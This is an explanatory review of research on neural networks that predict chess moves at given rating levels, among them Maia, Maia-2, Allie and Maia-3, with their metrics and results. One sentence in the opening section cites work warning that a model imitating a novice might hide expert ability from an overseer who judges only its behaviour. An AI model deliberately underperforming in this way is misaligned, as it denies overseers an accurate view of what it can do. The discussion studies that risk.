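# Modelling human skill levels so that AI systems can be followed by people and work well with them

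## What does it mean to model a human skill level?

Modelling a human skill level means building a computer system that predicts what a person of a given ability will do, mistakes included. Most artificial intelligence research aims instead to find the best available action. In chess, for example, suppose White's queen can capture an undefended rook, but the capture would let Black give checkmate on the next move. The best move avoids the checkmate. Many beginners would take the rook anyway, so a system that models beginners should predict the capture.

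*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two co-authors, 2020) changes the question from "What move should be played?" to "What move will a human at this skill level play?" The paper introduced Maia, a set of neural networks trained on ordinary players' chess games, and much of the later research starts from Maia.

Predicting human play, including errors, has several uses, among them sparring and teaching. Losing every game to a machine is no fun, so chess sites offer weakened programs as opponents, but players often find that these do not feel human. For teaching, CSSLab, the University of Toronto group behind Maia, suggests that a model could separate mistakes typical of a player's level from random slips, so that the player can work on the typical ones.

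A broader reason to model human skill is to help people work with machines. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg expect people to keep working alongside machines in many fields even after the machines outperform them, because the transition is long, regulations demand human oversight, or people enjoy the work. A machine's methods may then be hard to learn from, or even dangerous for a person to follow. A person checking a machine's work will also miss some of its errors, and a model of that person's skill level could in principle help predict which ones. However, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Playing Dumb* that a model imitating a novice may have lost access to expert knowledge or may just not be using it. An overseer who judges such a model only by its behaviour could underestimate what it can do.

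### Ratings

Any model of skill levels needs a measure of skill, and chess has a good one. A rating is a number that a federation or website computes from a player's results and revises as new results come in. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, put the range at roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest people. The system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo converts the gap between two ratings into an expected score, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw:

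expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players have d = 0 and each expect 0.5 points per game. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the stronger player expects 1/1.32, or about 0.76. The formula gives the same score for 76 wins and 24 losses in a hundred games as for 52 wins and 48 draws. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), uses a table in its regulations that also gives 0.76 for leads of 198 to 206 points.

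The expected score also determines how ratings change. FIDE multiplies the difference between the actual and expected scores by a constant, which is 20 for most established players below 2400. A player rated 200 points above their opponent gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a loss.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. This is why FIDE calls its scale "an arbitrary one". For the same reason, a rating has no fixed meaning outside the group of players who produced it. Lichess, the free chess site whose games supply much of the data in this field, uses a newer system called Glicko-2 and starts newcomers at 1500. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns users against comparing their ratings directly with those from other sites or from FIDE.

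Lichess also keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, so a person may be 1500 at one speed and 1700 at another. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines "blitz" as games with an estimated three to eight minutes per player, "rapid" as games of up to 25 minutes, and "classical" as anything longer. When researchers call a model "1500-level", they mean 1500 on a particular site and usually at particular speeds. On Lichess in 2020, a rating of 1500 was close to the middle. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg give a mean of 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000.

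### Engines, policies and clones

An engine is a program built to find the strongest move. In 1997, the engine Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match. Stockfish is the engine researchers most often use to judge other players' moves. Engines owe much of their strength to search, which means examining possible continuations before choosing a move. In the rook example, a program that considers only its own move finds a free rook, but it finds the checkmate if it also considers Black's reply.

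DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in the late 2010s, combines search with a neural network that has two outputs, a policy and a value estimate. The policy gives each possible move a probability. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes these probabilities as the weights that the network gives to moves at a "first glance". The value estimate ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The policy might put 60% on capturing a rook, and the value estimate might be favourable immediately after the capture. Monte Carlo tree search then plays out many short simulations, beginning with the moves that the policy favours, and those in which the capture leads to checkmate against AlphaZero lower its assessment of that move. AlphaZero plays the move that its simulations visited most often.

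AlphaZero trained on games against itself. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), search makes those games slightly better than the ones already in the training data, so the network keeps learning from better examples. No step in this process trains the program to play like a human.

A behavioural clone learns from recordings of people instead. Its builders show it situations and the actions that people took in them, and adjust it until its predictions come close to those actions. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls this the earliest approach to imitation learning. The usual aim was to acquire a skill, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the method assumes an expert who acts optimally. A model of skill levels drops that assumption. If players rated 1100 mistakenly take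 the rook, a good clone of them takes it too.

Cloning has a known weakness, which *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) describes as brittleness. The clone learns from recordings of situations that people got into. When it acts on its own, its choices may lead to situations that are rare in those recordings, where it has little data to base its predictions on.

To say how bad a mistake was, researchers need a scale. Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but the same loss in centipawns can be a disaster or a trifle. Lichess therefore converts the engine's score into a chance of winning:

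Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Losing 300 centipawns in an equal position lowers a player's win probability from 50% to about 25%, but losing 300 from a lead of 1,000 lowers it only from about 97.5% to 93%. This drop is the move's win-probability loss. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg call a move a blunder if the loss is 10 percentage points or more, and Jiao and colleagues use nearly the same threshold. The conversion from centipawns to win probability depends on which players' games it is based on. Lichess uses games between players rated 2300, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted results in their own data. A lead that a 2300-rated player would nearly always turn into a win may be much less safe for a beginner.

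### Why chess

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg set three requirements for a field in which to study these questions. Machines must be better than people at the task, so that the machine's own limits do not hinder it from imitating anyone. There must be many recorded decisions, each with its context, and the people who made them must range widely in skill.

Chess meets all of these unusually well. Machines had clearly overtaken people by 2005, but people kept playing, with more than a billion games played online in 2019 alone. Lichess' *Rated Games Dataset* now holds 7.14 billion standard games. The site records the positions, the moves, the time players took and each player's rating. Few professions could offer similar data. A hospital may record a doctor's diagnosis, but it has no agreed number for how good the doctor is, and it may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. Jiao and colleagues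 prefer chess to language for a related reason, which is that in ordinary text both a writer's proficiency and the knowledge it depends on are hard to define, let alone measure.

The features that make chess easy to study also limit what it can show. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and a strong engine can settle most arguments about which move was better. None of this holds in medicine or law, so only work in those fields can establish whether a result from chess carries over to them.

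### Skill, time and difficulty

Four years before Maia, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared how well a person's skill, the time available and the difficulty of the decision predict whether the person will make a mistake. To define mistakes without relying on a chess engine's evaluation, the study used endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position with at most six pieces under perfect play. Computers solved these positions by working backwards from finished games. The study counts a move as a blunder if it turns a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

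The researchers took about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about a million tournament games between top players. These yielded 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players in positions that the tablebase covers and that were not already lost. They measured a position's difficulty by its "blunder potential", the fraction of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a player moving at random would blunder.

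People do much better than random. If a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, the predicted error rate is β / (c − (c − 1)β). The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. When half of the legal moves are blunders, the predicted error rate is about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players.

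Difficulty affected the error rate more than skill did. Raising the blunder potential by 0.2 changed the error rate more than a difference of 600 rating points among the amateurs. Players rated 2700 erred more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict blunders in a sample where half of the decisions were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With only measures of difficulty, its accuracy was 75%. With only the two players' ratings it was 55%, and with only the time remaining it was 53%. Adding either the ratings or the time to the difficulty measures did not improve accuracy.

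Ratings can still predict the results of whole games well, probably because a game contains dozens of decisions and a small advantage on each adds up. By Elo's formula, a player rated 1800 should score about 97% against one rated 1200. Blunder potential also varied widely in the sample, from positions with almost no danger to positions with only one safe move, which left less for ratings to explain. When the researchers held the position fixed, in 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted errors with 62% accuracy. The study covers only endings with few pieces, and its amateur games allowed each side just three minutes, so its percentages may not hold for slower games or fuller boards.

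In several of the most common positions, stronger chess players blundered more often than weaker ones. A deliberate gamble cannot explain this, because the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain from a risk. A model that treats a weak player as a strong player with random errors mixed in would get these positions wrong. The model needs to learn how skill level and position interact. People also find this hard to judge. When 720 visitors to chess forums were asked in which of two positions a player had blundered, they were right 69% of the time, while the algorithm was right 79% of the time.

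### Average score, individual choices and usefulness

"Playing like a 1500" can mean several things, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

In the loosest sense, modelling a skill level means matching the average score of people at that level. A chess program does this if it wins and loses about as often as players rated 1500 do. But it could do so by playing perfectly for twenty moves and then giving away its queen, which no person does regularly. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note more generally that a person and a machine with similar overall accuracy may still make very different decisions in individual cases. For example, if two students each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly, there could be as many as 60 questions that only one of them got right.

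Matching individual choices is a stricter test. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most probable move is the one the person played. It cannot reach 100%, because players with the same rating choose different moves, and CSSLab observes that even the same person might choose differently if shown the same position twice. High accuracy does not ensure the right average score either. A model that always plays the most popular move among 1500-rated players leaves out their rarer errors and might well beat them.

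Being useful to people is another separate aim. CSSLab complains that engines recommend the moves they would play, which an average player should not always choose, because they may be unable to handle what comes next. A faithful copy of that player would avoid this problem, but the player would learn little from it. Usefulness therefore has to be tested with the people concerned, or with good stand-ins for them. Depending on the purpose, the test may be whether a weaker partner can carry on from where the machine stops, whether a learner improves, whether person and machine do better together than either does alone (complementarity), or whether a less capable reader can follow and correctly check the machine's work (legibility).

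## How is a network trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating?

Limiting how many moves ahead a strong chess engine searches makes it beatable, but McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that it does not make the engine play like a weak person. Chess sites usually weaken engines this way, and Lichess offers eight such opponents.

### Weakened engines

The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish. The first looked one move ahead and the last looked 15 ahead, counting each player's move separately. They also collected Lichess games from nine 100-point rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with both players in the same band. Each band supplied 10,000 games, or about 500,000 positions. The researchers left out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left, which may be close to random. In every remaining position, they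 checked whether the engine's move matched the person's.

The versions matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves, and every one of them did best on the 1900-rated players. The deepest searches were the best predictors at almost every level, including the low ones, although they play far better than the people at those levels. If a shallow search resembled a weak player's thinking, the shallow versions should have predicted weak players best. The differences between depths were small, however. In a similar test in *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), a depth of 15 matched 36.9% of the moves of players rated below 1600, and a depth of 3 matched 36.2%.

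Weakening an engine can make it worse at predicting a beginner's moves, because weak players are also trying to find good moves and often succeed. Tang and colleagues point out that an engine matches a person only when the move it rates best happens to be the one the person plays. Suppose a beginner finds the best move in 37 out of 100 positions. An engine that always plays the best move will match all 37. If it is weakened so that it goes wrong in 20 of the 100 positions, it loses some of those matches and gains a new one only when it makes the same mistake as the beginner. This seldom happens, probably because the two make mistakes for different reasons. A shallow search misses whatever lies beyond its depth, while a beginner may overlook a bishop on the far side of the board.

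McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran the same test on eight versions of Leela, an open-source implementation of AlphaZero, taken from different stages of its training. The strongest matched up to 46% of human moves, more than any version of Stockfish. But the players' ratings made little difference to any Leela version's accuracy. For example, one matched 40% of the moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Stopping the training early therefore produces a weaker player without making it play like people at a particular level.

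### Maia: a network for each rating band

Maia uses the same type of neural network as AlphaZero but learns from human games instead of self-play. The researchers sorted Lichess games into the nine rating bands, drew 12 million games for each band and trained a separate network on each set.

In each training step, the network receives a batch of positions and outputs a policy for each one. The training procedure compares each policy with the move the person played. If the person took a rook and the policy gave that move a probability of 20%, the procedure adjusts the network slightly to raise that probability. It makes the same adjustment whether the capture was good or bad. After 400,000 steps of 1,024 positions each, the network gives high probabilities to the moves that players in its rating band tend to choose. A second output learns to predict who won the game.

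Maia predicts the legal move with the highest probability, without using search. Adding ten simulations of Monte Carlo tree search lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search favours moves that turn out well, which often do not look natural to an average player.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also report that accuracy rose by about 3 points when the network received the previous six moves by each player. Later papers list Maia as a model without this history, so the version in their comparisons may have lacked it.

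The table shows the rating band on which each model was most accurate. The numbers after Leela are from its internal scale and do not correspond to Lichess ratings.

| Model | Band it predicted best | Accuracy on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 1900 | 39.1% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 1900 | 35.4% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 1000 | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela 2700 | 1400 | 40.2% |
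| Leela 3200 | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each Maia network was most accurate near the rating band it was trained on, and less accurate for weaker and stronger players. Accuracy usually peaked one band above the training band, perhaps because stronger players are generally easier to predict. On all nine bands, every Maia network predicted moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish and Leela. This was true even for blunders, although all the models predicted bad moves less accurately than good ones.

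Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 predicted the same move in 65% of positions, so most of what a network learns about human play applies at both levels. Using the wrong network lowers accuracy moderately. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Maia 1100 correctly predicted 51.5% of moves by players rated below 1600, and Maia 1900 predicted 48.5%. For players rated above 2000, the figures were 45.9% and 53.2%.

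### Predicting blunders

A teacher or an overseer who knows only the most probable move cannot tell how likely a mistake is. Suppose a position has one good move, which 30% of players find, and ten bad moves, each played by 7%. The good move is the most popular choice, but 70% of players make a mistake.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the next move would be a blunder (a win-probability loss of at least 10 points). It learned from 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves, all from games that Stockfish had already analysed. The test set had equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time with only the board as input, and 71.7% when it was also given information that a spectator could have, such as the players' ratings, the time they had left and the engine's evaluation of the position.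 A random forest, a simpler standard method, was right 56.4% of the time with only the board and 63.0% with the added information.

It is unclear how much of the four-point gain came from the ratings, because the engine's evaluation was added along with them. In the endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied, ratings had added nothing to measures of difficulty. The researchers also used their move-prediction networks to predict blunders, but the specialised networks did far better.

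It was easier to predict how a group would do. For positions that had come up more than ten times, the best network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players had blundered. Pooling decisions averages out some of the chance in each one. But positions seldom recur in the middle of a game, so this test covers almost nothing except openings and endings.

### One model for all levels

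Nothing keeps the predictions of separate networks consistent with each other, which is a drawback for studying how people improve. Tang and colleagues describe a puzzle in which Maia 1100 found a checkmate in one move but Maia 1700 did not. Separate networks also learn only from games between players of similar strength.

Maia-2 (Tang et al., 2024) is a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, an approach called skill conditioning. It divides ratings into eleven bands and learns an embedding for each, which is a list of 128 numbers that represents the band.

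The ratings have to influence how the network interprets the position, and Maia-2 does this with what its designers call skill-aware attention. The first part of the network turns the board into eight feature maps, which are grids of numbers that respond to different patterns. An attention layer then combines the maps. It computes a "query" and a "key" for each map, and the better the query of one map fits the key of another, the more the second map contributes to the new version of the first. Maia-2 adds the ratings to the queries:

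new query = query + W × (player's embedding, opponent's embedding)

W is a grid of weights that the model learns in training. Because the ratings change the queries, they also change which patterns count most. For example, in a position where taking a rook allows checkmate, the undefended rook might dominate at 1100 and the exposed king might get more weight at 1900. Tang and colleagues found that skill-aware attention raised accuracy to 52.7%, from 51.8% with a simpler design that just attaches the embeddings to the description of the board.

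The full Maia-2 was trained on 169 million games and reached an average accuracy of 53.3% across three groups of players, almost two percentage points more than any single Maia network. This comparison favours Maia-2 because no single Maia network was meant for all levels. Using the best of Maia 1100, 1500 and 1900 for each group gives an average of 52.4%, which reduces the lead to about 0.8 points.

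The gain in coherence was larger. Tang and colleagues measured how often the probability of the best move rose steadily with rating in a sample of 100,000 positions. It did so in 1% of positions for the separate networks and 27% for Maia-2. In the puzzle with the checkmate, Maia-2's probability for the right move rose from 22% at 1100 to 45% at 1900. The test is strict, since a position fails if the probability dips even slightly between neighbouring bands. Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because stronger players blunder more often in some positions, as Anderson and colleagues found.

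Changing the player's own rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

### Ratings as a mixture

Dividing ratings into bands treats a player rated 1599 like one rated 1500 and unlike one rated 1600. Giving every rating its own embedding would be worse, because there are few games for each exact number and the model would have no indication that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, solved this with a mixture. Their model, Allie, learns one embedding for a weak player, which stands for a rating of 500, and one for a strong player, which stands for 3000. Every other rating k is a blend of the two:

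embedding of k = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

For a player rated 1500, γ is (3000 − 1500) / 2500 = 0.6, so the embedding is 60% weak and 40% strong. At 1505 the shares are 59.8% and 40.2%, so the network gets almost the same input.

Tang and colleagues had chosen bands because people's play does not change in a straight line as they improve. A blend also allows for this, because the network's predictions need not change in a straight line even though its input does. For instance, the network might barely change its prediction between 1100 and 1500 and then switch to another move.

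Allie is built like a language model, with moves in place of words. It receives both players' ratings, the time limit and all the moves so far, and predicts the next move. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 91 million blitz games from 2022 and tested it on 884,049 positions from other games of that year. Its top choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the Maia network closest to each player's rating and 53.7% for GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

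A model of this kind is given only the moves, not the board, so it has to work out where every piece stands. Because of this, even a model meant to imitate strong players can benefit from training on weaker players' games. Li and Jiang (2026), in *Tracking vs. Deciding*, removed those games from the training data of a small model that also works from moves alone. Its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.8% in the opening but fell from 46.8% to 40.4% in the endgame, and it attempted illegal moves more often. Their explanation is that weak players reach unusual positions, which help the model learn to track the pieces. When they kept all the games but gave more weight to those of strong players, a larger model played better.

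### Maia-3: squares as tokens

Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues published in May 2026, receives the board directly, so it does not have to reconstruct it. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which processes its input as a set of units called tokens. Each of the 64 squares is a token that records which piece is there now and which was there in each of the seven previous positions. Each token also contains embeddings of the two players' ratings. As in Allie, each rating's embedding is a blend of a weak one and a strong one, but Maia-3 sets the weak end at 0 and the strong end at 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong.

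Attention then determines how much information each square takes from every other square. Language models usually include some measure of the distance between words, because nearby words tend to be more closely related, but distance is a poor guide in chess. The corners a1 and h8 are as far apart as possible, yet a bishop can travel between them in one move. The connections that matter also depend on the position, since a rook's path is irrelevant once the rooks are gone.

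Monroe and colleagues solve this with an adjustable attention bias. The model compresses the whole position into a short list of numbers and uses them to mix learned templates, each a table with an entry for every pair of squares. It adds the mixture to the ordinary attention scores, which strengthens some connections and weakens others. A mixture might, for example, link a rook to all the squares on its row and column. At the end, the model scores every combination of a starting square and a destination square and converts the scores into a policy.

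These are the results on the positions that Zhang and colleagues had put together:

| Model | Parameters | Top choice matches the human move |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | 57.1% |

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and how many it has is a rough measure of its size. The large Maia-3 did better than Allie with less than a quarter as many parameters.

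Replacing the adjustable attention bias in the small version of Maia-3 with a standard method of encoding positions lowered accuracy from 55.4% to about 54.7%. Removing the seven earlier board states instead lowered it to 54.0%. The large version was 1.7 points more accurate than the small one. History and size therefore contributed more to accuracy than the attention bias did. The comparison with Allie does not separate the effect of the design from that of the training data, because Maia-3 learned from games played between 2023 and 2025 and Allie from games played in 2022.

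Earlier positions help predict a player's next move because people follow plans, and their earlier moves reveal something about how they play. The earlier positions helped most with weaker players, and going back 31 positions instead of seven brought no further gain. This result contradicts Tang and colleagues, who left earlier moves out of Maia-2 and argued that the current position contains what a player needs to make a decision, and that any effect of history on human play was small. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports a bigger gain of 5.2 points from including the last 20 moves, although the model without them was right less than 48% of the time, which left more room for improvement.

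### Tests by other researchers

Accuracy figures from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the games in the test. Maia-2, for example, scored 53.3% in its designers' own test and 52.0% on Zhang and colleagues' positions. Ranking models therefore requires testing them on the same positions.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, compared three models on the original Maia benchmark of 11.3 million positions. Maia predicted the player's move 51.2% of the time, a version of Maia-2 for blitz games 53.0%, and Allie 57.2%. This confirms the ranking of the three models on data that Allie's designers did not choose.

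In the most recent comparison, from October 2026, Marcus (2026), *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, tested Maia-3 against Allie 2.0, a successor to Allie with 5.6 billion parameters, and Chessbook-1, which has 199 million. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and so has an interest in the result. The test used Lichess games from September 2026, which are more recent than the training data of all three models. One part used 28,000 blitz positions, with 4,000 from each of seven rating ranges and none from the last seconds on the clock. The table gives the share of moves that each model predicted correctly.

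| Players' rating | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 | Chessbook-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–1000 | 48.1% | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| 1000–1400 | 53.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| 1400–1800 | 55.5% | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| 1800–2200 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| 2200–2400 | 60.6% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| 2400–2600 | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| 2600 and above | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.5% |

Overall, Allie 2.0 predicted 57.5% of moves correctly and the other two 57.3%, which Marcus calls a statistical tie. Maia-2 predicted about 50% correctly. Versions of Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40%, so the 2020 finding about weakened engines still holds.

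The second part of the test used 30,000 random positions from rated games at all speeds, including moves made in the last seconds. Allie 2.0 was about a point ahead in most rating ranges. Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because it learned only from blitz games, and its designers had removed positions in which players were short of time. Marcus's own model did not have the best overall prediction score in either part, so the choice of test is less likely to have favoured it.

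### How accurate could a model be?

Allie 2.0 did no better than Maia-3 in the blitz test, despite having about 70 times as many parameters. This may be because both models are close to the highest achievable accuracy.

Prediction accuracy must have a limit, since players with the same rating often choose different moves. Suppose that in one position 40% of 1500-rated players castle, 35% move a knight and 25% push a pawn. A model that had these percentages exactly right would predict castling and be wrong 60% of the time. The highest possible accuracy is the share of players who choose the most popular move, averaged over all positions. Knowing who is playing would raise the limit but not remove it, since people do not always repeat their own choices.

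Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weak and intermediate players. They think these weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so most of the remaining uncertainty is part of the task and a better model could not remove it. They also think that strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to capture, so a better model could improve predictions more. In line with this, making Maia-3 larger helped several times as much with strong players as with weak ones.

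The three models in Marcus's test all score between 47% and 49% on the weakest players. This is indirect evidence of a limit on how accurately those players' moves can be predicted, because the models learned from similar data by similar methods and could share the same shortcomings. Measuring the limit directly would require many players of the same rating to face the same position, or the same players to face it more than once. Positions from the middle of a game almost never recur, so ordinary game records cannot provide this data.

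The limit on accuracy also depends on what information the model receives. Including the earlier board states raised accuracy by 1.4 points because they help distinguish players who have the same rating and face the same position. Including the time left on the clock could do the same. A limit of 50% would therefore apply to one set of inputs, not to human play in general.

For the very best players, models were clearly less accurate than they could be. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) took the medium version of Maia-3 and added a small network that adjusts its probabilities using Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 most likely moves. In blitz games by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%. Such players calculate far ahead, and a network that does not search may miss what they find. The rating at which search begins to matter is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that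 it improved Allie's predictions for players rated about 2300 and above, while Carlson supplied engine evaluations for blitz games only at ratings of 2800 and above.

Data at these levels also need careful checking. In Carlson's samples of players above 3000, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from engine accounts or accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules. Carlson removed them. Keeping them would mean largely testing how well a model predicts other machines.

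### What the top choice leaves out

Move-matching accuracy depends only on a model's first choice, not on the probabilities it assigns to each move. In the example above, one model might give the three moves their true shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, while another might give them 95%, 3% and 2%. Both predict castling, so both have an accuracy of 40%, but the second model almost rules out two moves that 60% of players choose. It would mislead anyone who wanted to know which mistakes to expect.

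The alternative is to average the probabilities that a model gave to the moves people actually played. With an ordinary average, the accurate model in the example scores 34.5% and the overconfident one 39.6%, so the worse model ranks higher. The geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities together and takes a root, heavily penalises a model for giving almost no chance to a move that is then played. By this measure the accurate model scores 33.9% and the overconfident one 10.8%.

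Siu and Istead use the ordinary average of the probabilities that a model gives to the moves people played. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, Allie's top choice matched the human move more often than their own model UniMaia-Aux's did (56.0% to 54.9%), but UniMaia-Aux gave the human move a higher average probability (44.3% to 43.5%). They suggest that UniMaia-Aux's probabilities are more realistic. They may be, but greater confidence could also raise the average.

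Marcus uses the geometric mean. The models are also close on this measure, with 27.9% for Allie 2.0, 27.6% for Maia-3 and 27.3% for Chessbook-1 in the blitz test. Maia-3's score rises from 19.4% for the weakest players to 33.8% for the strongest, so its predictions for the weakest players are much less certain than an accuracy of 48% might suggest.

Tang and colleagues report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a network gives to the moves people played, so lower is better. Maia-2 averaged 4.07, against 4.67 for the best of the older networks. This means Maia-2 typically gave the human move a probability of about 25%, compared with 21% for the older network. The improvement is clearer than the one in top-choice accuracy.

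In the same figures, the original Maia 1900 had a perplexity of 4.44 for players rated below 1600, while Maia 1100 had 5.05. By this measure, the network for stronger players modelled weaker players better, although Maia 1100 had predicted their moves more often. The two results come from different sets of games, which may explain part of the contradiction. But they leave some doubt about whether each original network captured the full range of choices at its level or mainly the most popular one.

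## Does a model that predicts players also play at their strength?

A model may predict the moves of 1500-rated players very well and still play far above or below 1500. It gives each possible move a probability, but in a game it has to choose one. If it always plays the most probable move, it tends to make fewer mistakes than the people it imitates. If it samples instead, drawing a move at random according to the probabilities, it makes more mistakes, possibly more than those people do.

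### Averaging away mistakes

Suppose 60% of players at some level find the right move in a position and the other 40% make various mistakes. A model that correctly predicts these percentages and always plays the most probable move will play the right move every time. This has the same effect as having a group of such players vote on each move, because the majority outvotes any one player who makes a mistake.

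In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much strength this adds. (The first author is not the Zhang who led the work on Allie.) They trained 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games from 2023, each using only games by players below a certain rating. The models received the moves as text, without ratings. The researchers then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model prefers its top choices. A temperature of T usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, nothing changes. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Near zero, the model almost always plays its first choice.

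At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. These ratings come from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had first established Lichess ratings for those levels in games against the Maia bots.

The model that learned from players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If 60% of players take a rook and overlook the same checkmate, the majority vote is also to take the rook. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity in the data. They also prove, under simplified assumptions, that a model sampling at T = 1 cannot outperform the best player it learned from, because its expected result is the average of the players' results. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues,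 2025) calls the removal of individual errors "skill denoising" and lists it as one of three ways a model can outdo the people it imitates.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) looked at the ratings that the original Maia bots had earned on Lichess. Only the weakest bots appeared to outperform the players they imitated. The bots improved much less from level to level than people do, and Maia 1900 appeared weaker than an average 1950-rated player at all but the fastest speeds. Averaging removes careless slips, but it cannot replace the calculation that strong players do before they move.

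### How rare blunders add up

If a model's probabilities were exactly right, sampling moves from them would produce each mistake as often as people make it. In practice they are slightly wrong, and a small excess of blunders adds up over a whole game. Suppose a model has an extra 1% chance of blundering on every move. Its chance of playing 40 moves without an extra blunder is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so it makes at least one in about a third of its games, and a strong opponent will usually win those.

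Putting an extra 1% of probability on a blunder hardly affects move-matching accuracy, because it almost never changes the model's first choice. Marcus gives a more extreme example of a model that always puts 95% on the right move and 5% on strange blunders. It would look like an excellent predictor but would blunder twice, on average, in a 40-move game.

### Allie's games against people

Researchers have to let a model play to find out how strong it is. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on Lichess against people rated from about 1000 to 2600. They define a well-calibrated system as one that scores 50% against opponents at every level, and they measure departures from this with the skill calibration error.

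They first sort the games into groups by the human player's rating, with each group covering 200 points. For each group they compute the system's performance rating, which is the average rating of its opponents plus an adjustment for its score. FIDE's table supplies the adjustment. It is 0 for a score of 50% and 193 points for a score of 75%. The error for the group is

skill calibration error = |system's performance rating − average rating of the human players|

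If a bot scores 75% against players with an average rating of 1500, its performance rating is 1693 and its error is 193. The error is an absolute value, so a bot that is 193 points too weak gets the same error.

The trial compared four versions of Allie with Maia over 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. For Maia, the researchers always used the network closest to the opponent's rating. Three versions of Allie were given the opponent's rating as their target. One of these sampled from its policy without search, while the other two added Monte Carlo tree search. The fourth, the "greedy" version, had a target of 2500 against everyone and always played its most probable move. The last two columns of the table give each system's performance rating against players rated about 1100 and about 2500.

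| System | Mean error | Largest error | Against 1100 | Against 2500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

When it sampled its moves without search, Allie was close to the right strength against beginners but more than 350 points too weak against players rated 2500. It scored only 11.1% against opponents above 2400. The greedy version, which always plays the move it rates most likely, did little better at the top, playing at 2260 with a target of 2500. Random sampling therefore explains only part of the sampled version's weakness, because the moves it rated most likely were also not good enough.

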